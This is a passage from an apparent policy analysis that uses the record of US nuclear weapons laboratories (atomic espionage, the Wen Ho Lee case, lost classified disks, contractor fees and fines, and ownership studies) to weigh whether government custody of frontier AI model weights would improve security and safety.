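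But the forecasters could also have been wrong about Soviet science. Before the German invasion of 1941, two Soviet physicists had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. The first spy report to the Soviets, a British study of how to make a bomb, reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it for months, because German troops were approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick.

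The spies mainly gave the Soviets certainty that their first bomb would work. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, used Fuchs's information to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. The bomb his team tested in 1949 was essentially a copy of the American one. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they tested it only in 1951, because the leadership wanted a first bomb that was certain to work. The physicists also repeated the American work independently, partly because they did not entirely trust the stolen information. For that reason, Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to put a number on the time saved. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says espionage made the Soviet bomb much faster and cheaper to build, but does not estimate the years saved.

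Finding uranium was at least as big an obstacle to the Soviet project as understanding the bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town at the end of the war, and Holloway reports that Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first reactor. All the Soviet spies together may have saved only twice that.

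Groves would not have been surprised that a rival eventually got the bomb. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals saw secrecy as a way to make a rival spend more time and money, and knew it could not keep the weapon from a rival forever. Wartime security also failed by that standard, though less completely than one might expect from the number of spies.

Stolen model weights would probably be worth more to a thief than a stolen bomb design. After stealing the design, the Soviets still had to build mines, reactors and factories, whereas someone with the weights of a finished model needs only enough computers to run it. But a frontier model loses much of its value within months, as Schneier and Sanders note, so its owner does not have to keep it secret for decades, and delaying a theft by a year would be a success.

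### Chinese warheads and the case against Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 US intelligence obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven American warheads. The most modern was the W-88, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. It blamed DOE's "completely inadequate" security for allowing China to get classified information on those seven warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Frank Murkowski, who chaired the Senate energy committee, told a hearing that China had stolen design information on nearly all the most advanced American weapons and that it might take 10 to 20 years to learn the full harm (U.S. Senate, *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE*, 2000).

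Few people disputed that China had obtained secrets, but there was disagreement over how much it had learned, from where, and how useful the information had been. In December 1999, a team of specialists at Stanford University that included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky published a critique of the Cox committee's report, objecting to its inflammatory language and to conclusions that the evidence did not support. Some of the information that the committee treated as stolen was available in public sources.

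The best official judgment came from American intelligence agencies, which concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88 warhead, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. The agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought it was more likely to use the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and they saw no resulting change in its deployed weapons. They could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much came from conferences, publications, careless leaks and its own research.

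A presidential panel led by the former senator Warren Rudman examined the case a few weeks later and agreed with this assessment. It also noted that key technical information on the W-88 had been available outside the laboratories since at least 1983, to many government and military offices and to private contractors. Yet the government opened only one investigation, into one of the seven warheads, and it considered only bomb designers at the weapons laboratories (President’s Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

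The investigation soon focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who wrote computer codes for weapon design at Los Alamos. Lee had visited China twice in the 1980s, with the laboratory's permission. The laboratory fired him in March 1999. The FBI discovered only afterwards that he had moved a large collection of classified codes onto an unclassified computer network and copied much of it onto portable tapes.

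In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, many of which carried a possible life sentence. They never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The government's case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony at an earlier bail hearing, and experts disagreed over how sensitive the codes were. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time served, apologized for the unfair way the executive branch had held him, and said its leaders had embarrassed the whole nation.

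A Justice Department review found that DOE's original inquiry was deeply flawed. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that Lee's ethnicity was a large part of why he became a suspect. Many Asian American scientists concluded the same, and some groups called for a boycott of the laboratories. Many leading AI researchers come from China, so if AI research were put under government security, a badly run hunt for spies could do far more harm by driving researchers away than spies could.

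The evidence does not fully clear Lee. He made the tapes without permission and said he had thrown them away, and the FBI searched a landfill without finding them. But nobody has shown that he gave them to anyone. The case shows how easily one employee could take secret codes out of a government laboratory without anyone noticing for years.

The government did prove one case from that period. In 1997 Peter Lee, who was not related to Wen Ho Lee, admitted telling Chinese scientists in 1985 about secret work on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He had worked at both Livermore and Los Alamos. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house.

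### The Rudman panel

In a 90-day inquiry, Rudman's panel interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites, including all three weapons laboratories. It concluded that DOE had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered. They had long experience with secret agencies. One had been deputy director of the NSA, and another, the physicist Sidney Drell, had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades.

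The panel found the laboratories' guards, fences and electronic sensors impressive, and even thought they had bought too many guns. Los Alamos owned more than four for each armed officer. But a foreign agent could probably get a visitor's pass and start a conversation instead of breaking in. Annual foreign visits to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, while the budget for catching spies fell almost every year. In 1994 DOE let Los Alamos and Sandia skip background checks on many visitors to save money and reduce a backlog. The panel still wanted the visits to continue, because some visitors had made contributions that almost nobody else could have made.

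Clearances were also badly managed. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission's new security director inherited more than 13,000 unfinished background investigations, and forty years later congressional auditors counted more than 120,000. DOE also gave clearances to people who did not need them, sometimes only to shorten their walk from the parking lot. One laboratory gave more than 2,000 such employees access to nuclear weapons data.

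Computers were the weakest point. In 1986 inspectors warned one laboratory that a user could move classified files to an unclassified part of the system undetected. In 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that this had happened at Los Alamos. The panel found that after Richardson had shut down the classified computers for weeks to fix them, a dishonest employee could still copy weapon secrets onto a tape and walk out with it.

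Nobody seemed to be in charge of fixing these problems. Nine DOE security organizations had some authority over Sandia before Richardson reorganized the department. When the panel asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." Nine Secretaries of Energy had served in 22 years, and the panel thought that career officials had learned to defeat reforms by waiting for the next Secretary. The changes a task force recommended in 1990 had all but disappeared two years later under a new administration. President Clinton ordered an overhaul of counterintelligence (detecting and stopping spies) in February 1998, but the laboratories did not receive a plan for carrying it out until March 1999.

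The panel blamed attitudes as well as organization. It described scientists who doubted that administrators understood their work well enough to judge its risks, and managers whose attitudes to security ranged from grudging acceptance to "smug disregard". At one laboratory, a safe containing restricted data turned out to be unsecured, and guards had not checked it since August 1998. An official reportedly suggested that this was not a real lapse because the door opened only if someone jiggled the lock.

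DOE's own inspectors and Congress's auditors had reported much the same faults for more than twenty years, and this written record is the most convincing part of the panel's case. The panel's account of attitudes is weaker, because it rests largely on interviews with officials whom it promised not to name. The panel documented many ways to steal secrets but far fewer actual thefts. It found evidence of only sporadic penetrations by foreign spies, and it admitted that the true damage might never be known.

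The panel's model for good security was another government agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates spy satellites. The office relies on private contractors much as DOE does, yet a senior CIA official told the panel that it had the best security system in the government. Its security officers had a vote in decisions at every level, each satellite program paid for security out of its own budget, and contractors who failed its standards could lose part of their fee. At the Senate hearing, Senator Thad Cochran made a similar point about the nuclear propulsion program that DOE and the Navy ran together, which had kept its secrets and avoided almost all accidents. Supporters of state custody can fairly say that a government has kept secrets well, but they cannot assume that the next project would resemble these programs more than it resembled Los Alamos.

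### Lost disks and papers taken home

Congress answered the panel's report by creating NNSA. Less than a year after the report, on May 7, 2000, Los Alamos staff found that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held classified information for a team that would disarm a terrorist's nuclear bomb. They turned up more than a month later in a secure area that investigators had already searched twice. Richardson told senators there was no evidence of espionage. He also said the drives were not encrypted, so anyone who found them could have read them. Rudman complained that DOE had ignored his panel's advice and should adopt the kind of security found at "a remote U.S. Army post in Timbuktu" (Nextgov, *DOE ignored year-old security report*).

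Four years later Los Alamos reported that two more classified disks had disappeared. In the same month a laser injured a student's eye, and on July 16, 2004 the director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Some of it did not resume until the following January. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, and that someone had made bar-code labels for them and entered the labels in the inventory. NNSA still cut the contractor's fee by about two thirds, because the laboratory had kept track of its secrets so poorly that it could not tell a theft from a clerical error. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

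This was an expensive mistake, but the scandal arose only because the laboratory counted its disks and took a possible loss seriously.

In October 2006, police answering a call about a domestic dispute at a mobile home in Los Alamos found signs of drug dealing and hundreds of pages of classified material, some on paper and some on memory sticks. Jessica Quintana, a contract worker who had been scanning old weapons records, had taken the material home. She said she did it to catch up on work, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. There was no sign that anyone had passed the secrets on, but the laboratory's security had not noticed they were gone. DOE proposed $3.3 million in fines against the laboratory's old and new contractors. In January 2007 the Secretary of Energy dismissed the head of NNSA, Linton Brooks, citing repeated security failures.

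In all three cases the employees had permission to handle the material, and none seems to have meant any harm, so a background check would not have helped much. For model weights, the equivalent precautions are mostly technical. The owner should keep few copies, encrypt them, block removable drives and record who opens each copy. An accurate count matters most, because an owner who doesn't know how many copies exist cannot know whether one is missing. A company can do all of this as well as a government can.

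### Intruders on foot and online

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, which stores most of the country's weapons-grade uranium. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two men in their fifties and sixties. They reached the outer wall of the main storage building, painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood and struck it with hammers before a guard confronted them. In 1999, Rudman's panel had thought fences and guards were the strongest part of the security system.

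DOE's inspector general found that a camera that should have shown the break-in had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. False alarms were so common that staff no longer took alarms seriously. The activists did not get inside, and people with tools and explosives would have had to get through much heavier barriers to reach the uranium, but armed attackers would still have gained valuable time. Staff had come to accept each of these failures, much as they had at PF-4.

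In 2004 Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia, traced a series of intrusions into American defense networks back to China and gave his findings to the Army and the FBI. Sandia fired him for it in early 2005, and a jury later awarded him more than $4 million. Around the same time, a hacker stole personal records of about 1,500 people who worked for NNSA's contractors. Brooks learned of the theft in 2005, but the Secretary of Energy did not hear of it until 2006. In 2020 DOE found malicious software on its business networks, including NNSA's. Russian intelligence had hidden it in an update to a widely used SolarWinds program.

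The latest known intrusion began on July 18, 2025, when hackers used newly discovered flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organizations, including NNSA. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China. DOE said the hackers had reached only a very small number of its systems, partly because it had moved most of its documents to Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaws. It said it knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. That October, the trade press reported a related break-in at the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The reports differed on whether Chinese or Russian hackers were responsible.

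Nobody has publicly shown that hackers reached weapon designs in any of these attacks. The main reason is probably that the laboratories keep classified work on separate networks with no internet connection. This is the best evidence that state secrecy rules work against outsiders, but the protection would be difficult to extend to commercial AI. A government model for defense work could run on an isolated network, but a model that serves millions of customers has to run on computers that accept outside requests, with the weights on or near those computers. The owner can still limit how much data leaves the building, so that copying the whole model would take months and attract attention. But state ownership would remove the outside connection only if the government also stopped selling the service.

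### What the crackdowns cost

Richardson and his successors responded to the Lee case and the missing hard drives with lie-detector tests, limits on foreign visitors and a "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes. In 2000 Richardson set up a Commission on Science and Security under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its 19 members came from science, the military, intelligence and law enforcement, and they reported in May 2002.

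The commission found that DOE's policies risked harming both its science and its security. The stricter rules applied even to laboratories that did no classified work, and they had damaged morale most at the three weapons laboratories. Yet the commission found no scientist who thought secrets unimportant, and no security officer who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed over which information was dangerous. Scientists had come to believe that security officers cared more about proving compliance than protecting secrets, while security officers believed that scientists could not be trusted without detailed rules.

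In *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology), Hamre wrote that the reforms had made DOE's old management problems "dramatically worse". After Congress created NNSA, for example, the department had two counterintelligence programs with separate chiefs, which made it harder to assemble the scattered clues that expose a spy. The commission also found that DOE had no method for deciding which secrets most needed protection, so its security spending had no clear rationale. Most of the new money had gone into a paper-based system that needed a lot of staff.

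Hamre's remedy was to treat the secrets as a few "islands" in an "ocean" of open research and defend the islands well. His commission wanted each laboratory's director to answer for both science and security, and lie detectors to be used mainly in investigations. Rudman's panel would probably have agreed with much of this, since it too wanted clear lines of authority and admired agencies that made security part of ordinary work. They differed most over trust, which Hamre thought every security system needed in order to work and Rudman's panel thought many managers had shown they did not deserve.

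Model weights suit Hamre's approach better than most secrets do, because they are one kind of file and only a few people need direct access to them. An AI developer could guard them very strictly and still let most of its researchers publish, travel and talk to colleagues elsewhere. Guarding the whole organization that strictly would bring back the problems of 2000. It would also do little to protect secrets that people carry in their heads, because the scientists who know them would still leave for other jobs. In 2022 the security firm Strider counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos since 1987 and then returned to China to do research. Most had done unclassified work, and their moves were legal.

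### Cases that came to light

Every known spy was caught or at least identified, so the record also contains successes. American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall from Soviet messages in the secret Venona program. An FBI informant high in the American Communist Party uncovered Seborer. In 2010 the FBI arrested Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had once worked at Los Alamos, after he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. Mascheroni was dealing with an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty and went to prison for five years. The public rarely hears about attempts that security officers stop earlier, and it can't hear about spies nobody has found, so the known cases don't give a reliable rate of success or failure.

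Investigators were often slow to identify spies, and proving their guilt was even harder. Fuchs had been spying for about eight years when codebreakers identified him. The FBI suspected Hall by the early 1950s, but it could not charge him unless he confessed or it revealed Venona, and he remained free until his death in 1999. According to Rudman's panel, another espionage investigation that began in the late 1970s ended without a prosecution because neither the suspect nor the foreign agent confessed. The panel also found that the FBI sometimes left suspects in sensitive jobs to gather more evidence, and that someone under investigation could get a clearance renewed.

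If a spy stole model weights, an arrest years later would come too late to prevent the harm, though it might deter other thieves. The FBI and the codebreakers exposed these spies with methods that did not require the government to own the spies' workplaces. The FBI already investigates thefts of trade secrets from private companies. It could also warn an AI company about a suspected spy, which supports Hadshar and Davidson's view that the state can help companies without taking over their models.

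## What caused the lapses

In both the accidents and the losses of secrets at the weapons laboratories, people got used to ignoring an existing rule, and the officials responsible often learned of this late. State ownership could be to blame, because a government laboratory cannot go bankrupt. Other possible causes are deadlines, the arrangement that lets DOE judge its own work, and the use of private contractors, who work for a fee. The cause matters for AI. If the contractors' profits caused the lapses, a government that employed the researchers itself might do better, but if deadlines caused them, a change of owner would achieve little.

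### How a contractor earns its fee

The government repays an operating contractor's costs, including spending on safety, so the contractor's profit is its fee. Part of the fee is fixed, and the rest, called the at-risk fee, depends on the grade that NNSA gives the contractor each year.

In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, Robbins (2024), a senior NNSA official, graded Triad on five goals and set its fee for running Los Alamos in the year that ended that September.

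| Part of the fee | Available | Earned | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $11.1 million | $10.5 million | 94% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | $2.6 million | 92% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | 100% |
| Mission enablement | $7.0 million | $5.8 million | 83% |
| Leadership | $4.2 million | $3.8 million | 90% |
| All at-risk fee | $27.8 million | $25.4 million | 91% |
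| Fixed fee | $25.1 million | $25.1 million | 100% |
| Total | $52.9 million | $50.4 million | 95% |

The table has no separate line for safety, which counts toward "mission enablement" along with areas such as security, finance and computing. Triad did worst on that goal and lost about $1.2 million for it, or 2 percent of its maximum fee. If it had earned nothing for mission enablement and the same for everything else, it would still have collected $44.7 million. The whole fee is also small compared with the laboratory's spending. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, values Triad's contract, which can run for about ten years, at up to $48.3 billion, so the fee is roughly 1 percent of the money Triad handles.

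For the following year NNSA gave construction a goal of its own, and mission enablement fell from 25 to 15 percent of the at-risk fee. NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) lists seven objectives under mission enablement, one of which covers safety, health, the environment, quality and waste. The plan doesn't weight the objectives, but if all seven counted equally, this one would be worth about $610,000 of the $28.5 million at risk. NNSA also treats safety as an implicit part of every other goal, and a serious accident can limit the grades for all of them. Poor safety habits therefore carry a small penalty unless they lead to a serious accident, which can carry a large one.

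Triad's grades for 2025 fit this pattern. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) credits Triad with delivering its first pit for the stockpile almost three months early. It also criticizes torn gloves, contamination and broken radiation rules at PF-4. Across the laboratory, poor control of electrical equipment had given workers shocks, and some fire systems had long been impaired without a clear plan to fix them. Triad still earned 85 percent of the fee for mission enablement and 89 percent overall.

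That was a typical result. According to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, the contractors at Y-12, Pantex, Kansas City, Sandia and the Nevada test site all earned about 92 percent. A contractor can lose more when its pay depends on precisely defined milestones. The Savannah River contractor earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million from such incentives. Milestones are easier to count than careful habits, so contractors have a reason to put output first.

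The grades have not always been public. A watchdog group had to sue NNSA for them in 2012, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Feds Give Los Alamos Lab “Very Good” in Accelerating Nuclear Arms Race* (2026).

### Fines

DOE can also fine a contractor. Its enforcement staff investigate a serious event and send a notice of violation, which assigns each violation a severity level and proposes a penalty. Level I covers violations that could kill or seriously injure someone. DOE can then reduce or cancel the penalty, for example because the contractor has since fixed the problem. It cannot impose a fine if NNSA has already withheld part of the contractor's fee for the same violation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at most American workplaces, has no authority here because Congress left this work to DOE.

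In August 2011 an experiment at Sandia sprayed molten lithium onto a coolant pipe, causing an explosion that lifted the building's roof and knocked a worker to the floor. DOE's investigators wrote that the project was far enough behind schedule "to encourage short cuts". Three years later DOE proposed a $412,500 fine but waived all of it, citing improvements in Sandia's safety culture. By then a battery fire had spread toxic fumes through another Sandia building, and a detonator had gone off in a worker's hand. DOE issued no fine for those two accidents because NNSA had already withheld $686,000 of the contractor's fee, partly over the detonator. The contractor still received $26.3 million that year, slightly more than its ten-year average.

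These details and the following figures come from the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017). Over ten years, DOE waived or reduced 19 of 21 major fines, which cut their total from $7.3 million to $4.0 million. The contractors made more than $2 billion in profit over the same period, so the fines cost them about one week's profit.

NNSA responded that it punishes contractors mainly by cutting their fees. In Reif's *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized*, Klotz says the agency withheld more than $82 million from Los Alamos between 2013 and 2016 over safety and operational problems. Most of that was for 2014, when the drum from Los Alamos burst at WIPP and the contractor lost $57 million, or 90 percent of its at-risk fee. That is a large loss for most companies, but it was less than 4 percent of the $1.5 billion that the Center for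 Public Integrity estimated the accident had cost the government by 2017.

A contractor with good grades can also earn extra contract years without competing for them. In 2012 Livermore fell two points short of the 80 percent it needed for an extension. Neile Miller, who later pressed for the PF-4 shutdown, added $541,527 to its fee, which raised it above the threshold. She also gave Los Alamos a waiver so that it would qualify. Miller told Congress this was a "one-time pass" to support the laboratories' new directors. Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general for 17 years, thought reopening a contract to competition was the strongest penalty available. DOE seldom used it, and the average contract lasted 17 years with extensions.

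Heavier penalties may not have worked. In a 2010 memo that the reporters obtained, a Sandia official dismissed the idea that contractors work harder when their fee is at risk, writing "we just don't operate that way". Sandia wanted a larger fixed fee at the time, so the official had a motive to say this. But if the official was right, the contractors' pursuit of profit is also a poor explanation for the lapses.

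### Los Alamos under three operators

The history of Los Alamos is close to a test of how the profit motive affects lapses. The University of California ran the laboratory alone until 2006 for a fee of less than $10 million a year. After the lost disks and the long shutdown of 2004, DOE opened the contract to competition and chose a for-profit consortium of the university and three companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel. The non-profit Triad has run the laboratory since November 2018. In Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*, a University of California executive says that getting rid of the profit-seeking mindset was key to keeping the university on the management team.

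Los Alamos had serious lapses under all three of its operators. The University of California ran it during all three of its deaths from criticality accidents and during Klaus Fuchs's spying. The laboratory's criticality safety program was already failing federal standards when the consortium took over, as DOE later reported.

The consortium did not repair the program. It promised to meet the standards in 2007, then in 2008, 2010 and 2011. It told DOE that it had set up a board to analyze the problems, but in 2010 DOE found no records that the board had ever met. In 2015 NNSA threatened a fine of more than $500,000 for the continuing faults, then dropped it. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Los Alamos broke criticality rules three times as often in 2016 as DOE's 23 other nuclear sites combined, though some of that gap may reflect closer scrutiny after the shutdown.

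Profit incentives probably did some harm in those years. NNSA offered the consortium millions of dollars for meeting deadlines at PF-4, and Doug Bowen, the criticality expert, thought this led managers to push the limits. NNSA also offered a bonus for meeting basic criticality standards, which Bowen thought should not need a reward. The consortium earned $558.8 million in ten years, 78 percent of the maximum and the lowest share among the eight weapons contracts that the reporters compared. The government therefore paid it less because of its poor record, but the record did not improve. Ernest Moniz, then Secretary of Energy, said the lapses contributed to the decision to replace the consortium.

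Under Triad the criticality program has improved, and NNSA's 2025 report describes the overall trend as positive, but PF-4 has still had the leaks and the four preventable fires. Triad has no shareholders, but its 2024 fee was close to the consortium's average of $56 million a year, though on a much bigger budget. In 2023 NNSA extended Triad's contract to November 2028 by exercising five one-year options at once (Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*). NNSA thereby gave up its yearly decision on whether to keep the contractor, a weaker version of the threat that Friedman valued most.

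Lapses occurred before, during and after the for-profit years, so the profit motive can't be their only cause. The comparison does not show which operator was safest. The University of California was a partner in all three arrangements, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*. Most of the workforce stayed each time, and PF-4 is the same building. The work went from making very few pits to round-the-clock shifts, and the number of people writing up mistakes also changed. DOE also replaced the university and the consortium after bad years, when some improvement was likely whoever took over.

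### Deadlines and self-regulation

Deadline pressure appears in the record under every operator. A 2013 Los Alamos study, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, found nearly three glovebox leaks a month at PF-4. Most had ordinary causes, such as inattention or a cart rolling into a glove, but some happened because staff rushed to meet a deadline or knowingly took a chance. Four years later the laboratory's criticality chief and NNSA's only criticality expert there warned colleagues that "operations always wants it yesterday". The staff who packed the drum that burst at WIPP were also working to meet a deadline that DOE had promised New Mexico.

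The government set most of these deadlines. Congress wrote targets for pit production capacity into law, rising from 20 pits a year by 2025 to 80 by 2027. Don Nichols, NNSA's safety chief until 2016, thought the purpose of the work added to the pressure. He told the reporters that managers did not mean to say safety was unimportant, but they believed they were making a weapon that would keep people safe, and the urgency "can be overwhelming". A government AI project meant to stay ahead of China would face the same kind of pressure, even without customers or shareholders.

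Deadlines cannot explain all the lapses. The 2011 photograph of the plutonium rods had no deadline, and much of PF-4 was still idle in 2016, when Los Alamos broke many criticality rules.

Self-regulation helps to explain why known faults lasted so long. DOE relied heavily on contractors' reports about themselves, partly because it had so few people to check them. A 2013 study for DOE found that each NNSA procurement employee was responsible for about $287 million in contracts, 31 times the federal average. At the Nevada test site, more than 30 people inhaled uranium after someone switched off the radiation alarms. Federal investigators found safety faults that oversight groups had reported years earlier and nobody had fixed. The site's operators earned at least 90 percent of their available profit every year from 2013 to 2016, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *More than 30 nuclear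 experts inhale uranium*.

Deadlines and self-regulation reinforce each other. When DOE's officials stop unsafe work, they delay their own program, and at PF-4 they have no other site to turn to. State ownership probably does its harm through this lack of alternatives, because a government usually owns only one of something, and the only one is hard to close. With several AI companies, a regulator could at least shut one of them.

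### Public and private owners in other fields

The weapons complex has no private counterpart, so the best evidence on the effects of ownership comes from industries where governments and companies do the same work. Davies and Probst found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. They also called DOE's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. But governments own most sewage plants, so they would be expected to own most of the failing ones too, and the two-thirds share means little without a comparison of similar public and private facilities.

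Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made that comparison using records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. For each law, they estimated how much more often a publicly owned facility broke the rules than a private one in the same state and year, adjusting for factors such as the facility's size, its past violations, and local income and unemployment.

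| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9 percent more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20 percent more likely |
| Drinking water health violations | 14 percent more |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29 percent more |
| Financial penalty for a clean air violation | 20 percent less likely |
| Formal enforcement for a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely, which could be chance |

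The percentages are relative to the average, except in the last row. The first two amount to differences of only about one percentage point, since most facilities of either kind complied. The gap in testing and reporting is the most informative because managers decide whether to take the samples, while a utility may have poor river water through no fault of its own.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the results by arguing that compliance is harder for public agencies than for companies, and that punishment threatens them less. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A company that keeps breaking the law may lose its business, but the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically threaten to close the Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority,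 a federal power company, lost a series of legal fights over the Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress. The political scientists Wilson and Rachal had already written in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

This is strong evidence against assuming that public owners obey safety rules better than private ones, but it concerns routine pollution. Most of the public facilities belonged to towns and counties, and only 64 of the power plants and hospitals were federal. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky says privatization is one possible solution, but governments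 could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives.

The weapons laboratories combine features of public and private owners. Like a public agency, they depend on Congress for money and are too important to close, though private firms and universities run them. DOE can penalize these operators, but it waived nearly half of the penalties it proposed.

Nuclear power is the closest technical comparison. From the late 1990s, many states let electricity prices vary with the market, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This excludes the effect of anything that affected all reactors alike, such as a new federal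 rule. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, and they also produced more electricity.

Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. Managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid incidents because a reactor can't sell power while it is shut down. A regulated utility could more easily recover its losses from customers.

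The sellers were mostly private utilities with regulated prices, so the study compares two kinds of private owner and cannot show whether companies are safer than the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated all the reactors throughout. The study does show that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous plant less safe, provided that accidents cost the owner money and an outside regulator oversees the plant. But the data cover only common events such as equipment failures, because meltdowns are too rare to compare.

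Injury rates suggest the opposite. DOE's contractors have for years reported fewer than half as many recordable injuries per hour worked as private industry as a whole. In 2017, NNSA gave the Center for Public Integrity a chart on which its sites lost fewer workdays to accidents than comparable industries. But NNSA had used the 2015 industry figure for every year, which hid that industry was improving while its own sites were not.

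Injury rates at the laboratories are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, mainly because they mostly count falls, cuts and strains. The laboratories also employ many people at desks, and contractors report their own injuries. BP's injury rate was improving before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken that improvement for evidence that its refineries were under control.

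### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of research explain why some organizations have disasters, and neither puts much weight on ownership. The sociologist Charles Perrow began one with *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency water supply.

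Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast that people have no time to work out what is wrong. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

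Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan searched the records of the American bomber and missile forces and found many more close calls than the official history suggested. In one, an alarm meant to protect nuclear weapons nearly sent them into the air. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

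Sagan added politics to Perrow's account. Commanders have goals besides safety, and they have careers to protect, so they tend to play down close calls or blame them on junior officers. Secrecy makes this easier, and the organization learns less from its mistakes.

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that ought to have had frequent disasters but did not, including air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and Navy aircraft carriers. They found that leaders put safety first and paid for backup staff and equipment, and that staff trained constantly. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. These organizations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl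 Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The carrier's aircraft landed elsewhere while the crew searched the deck, and the next day the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony.

Neither theory fits the weapons complex perfectly. The 1957 fire at Rocky Flats resembles one of Perrow's accidents, because the fans meant to clear the smoke spread the fire. Most lapses were simpler. The drum that burst at WIPP took about ten weeks to heat up, and packers had already seen foam and smoke. The process was slow and clear enough for people to stop it. The norm that La Porte's group found on aircraft carriers was missing, where a junior person who stopped work over a doubt could expect thanks.

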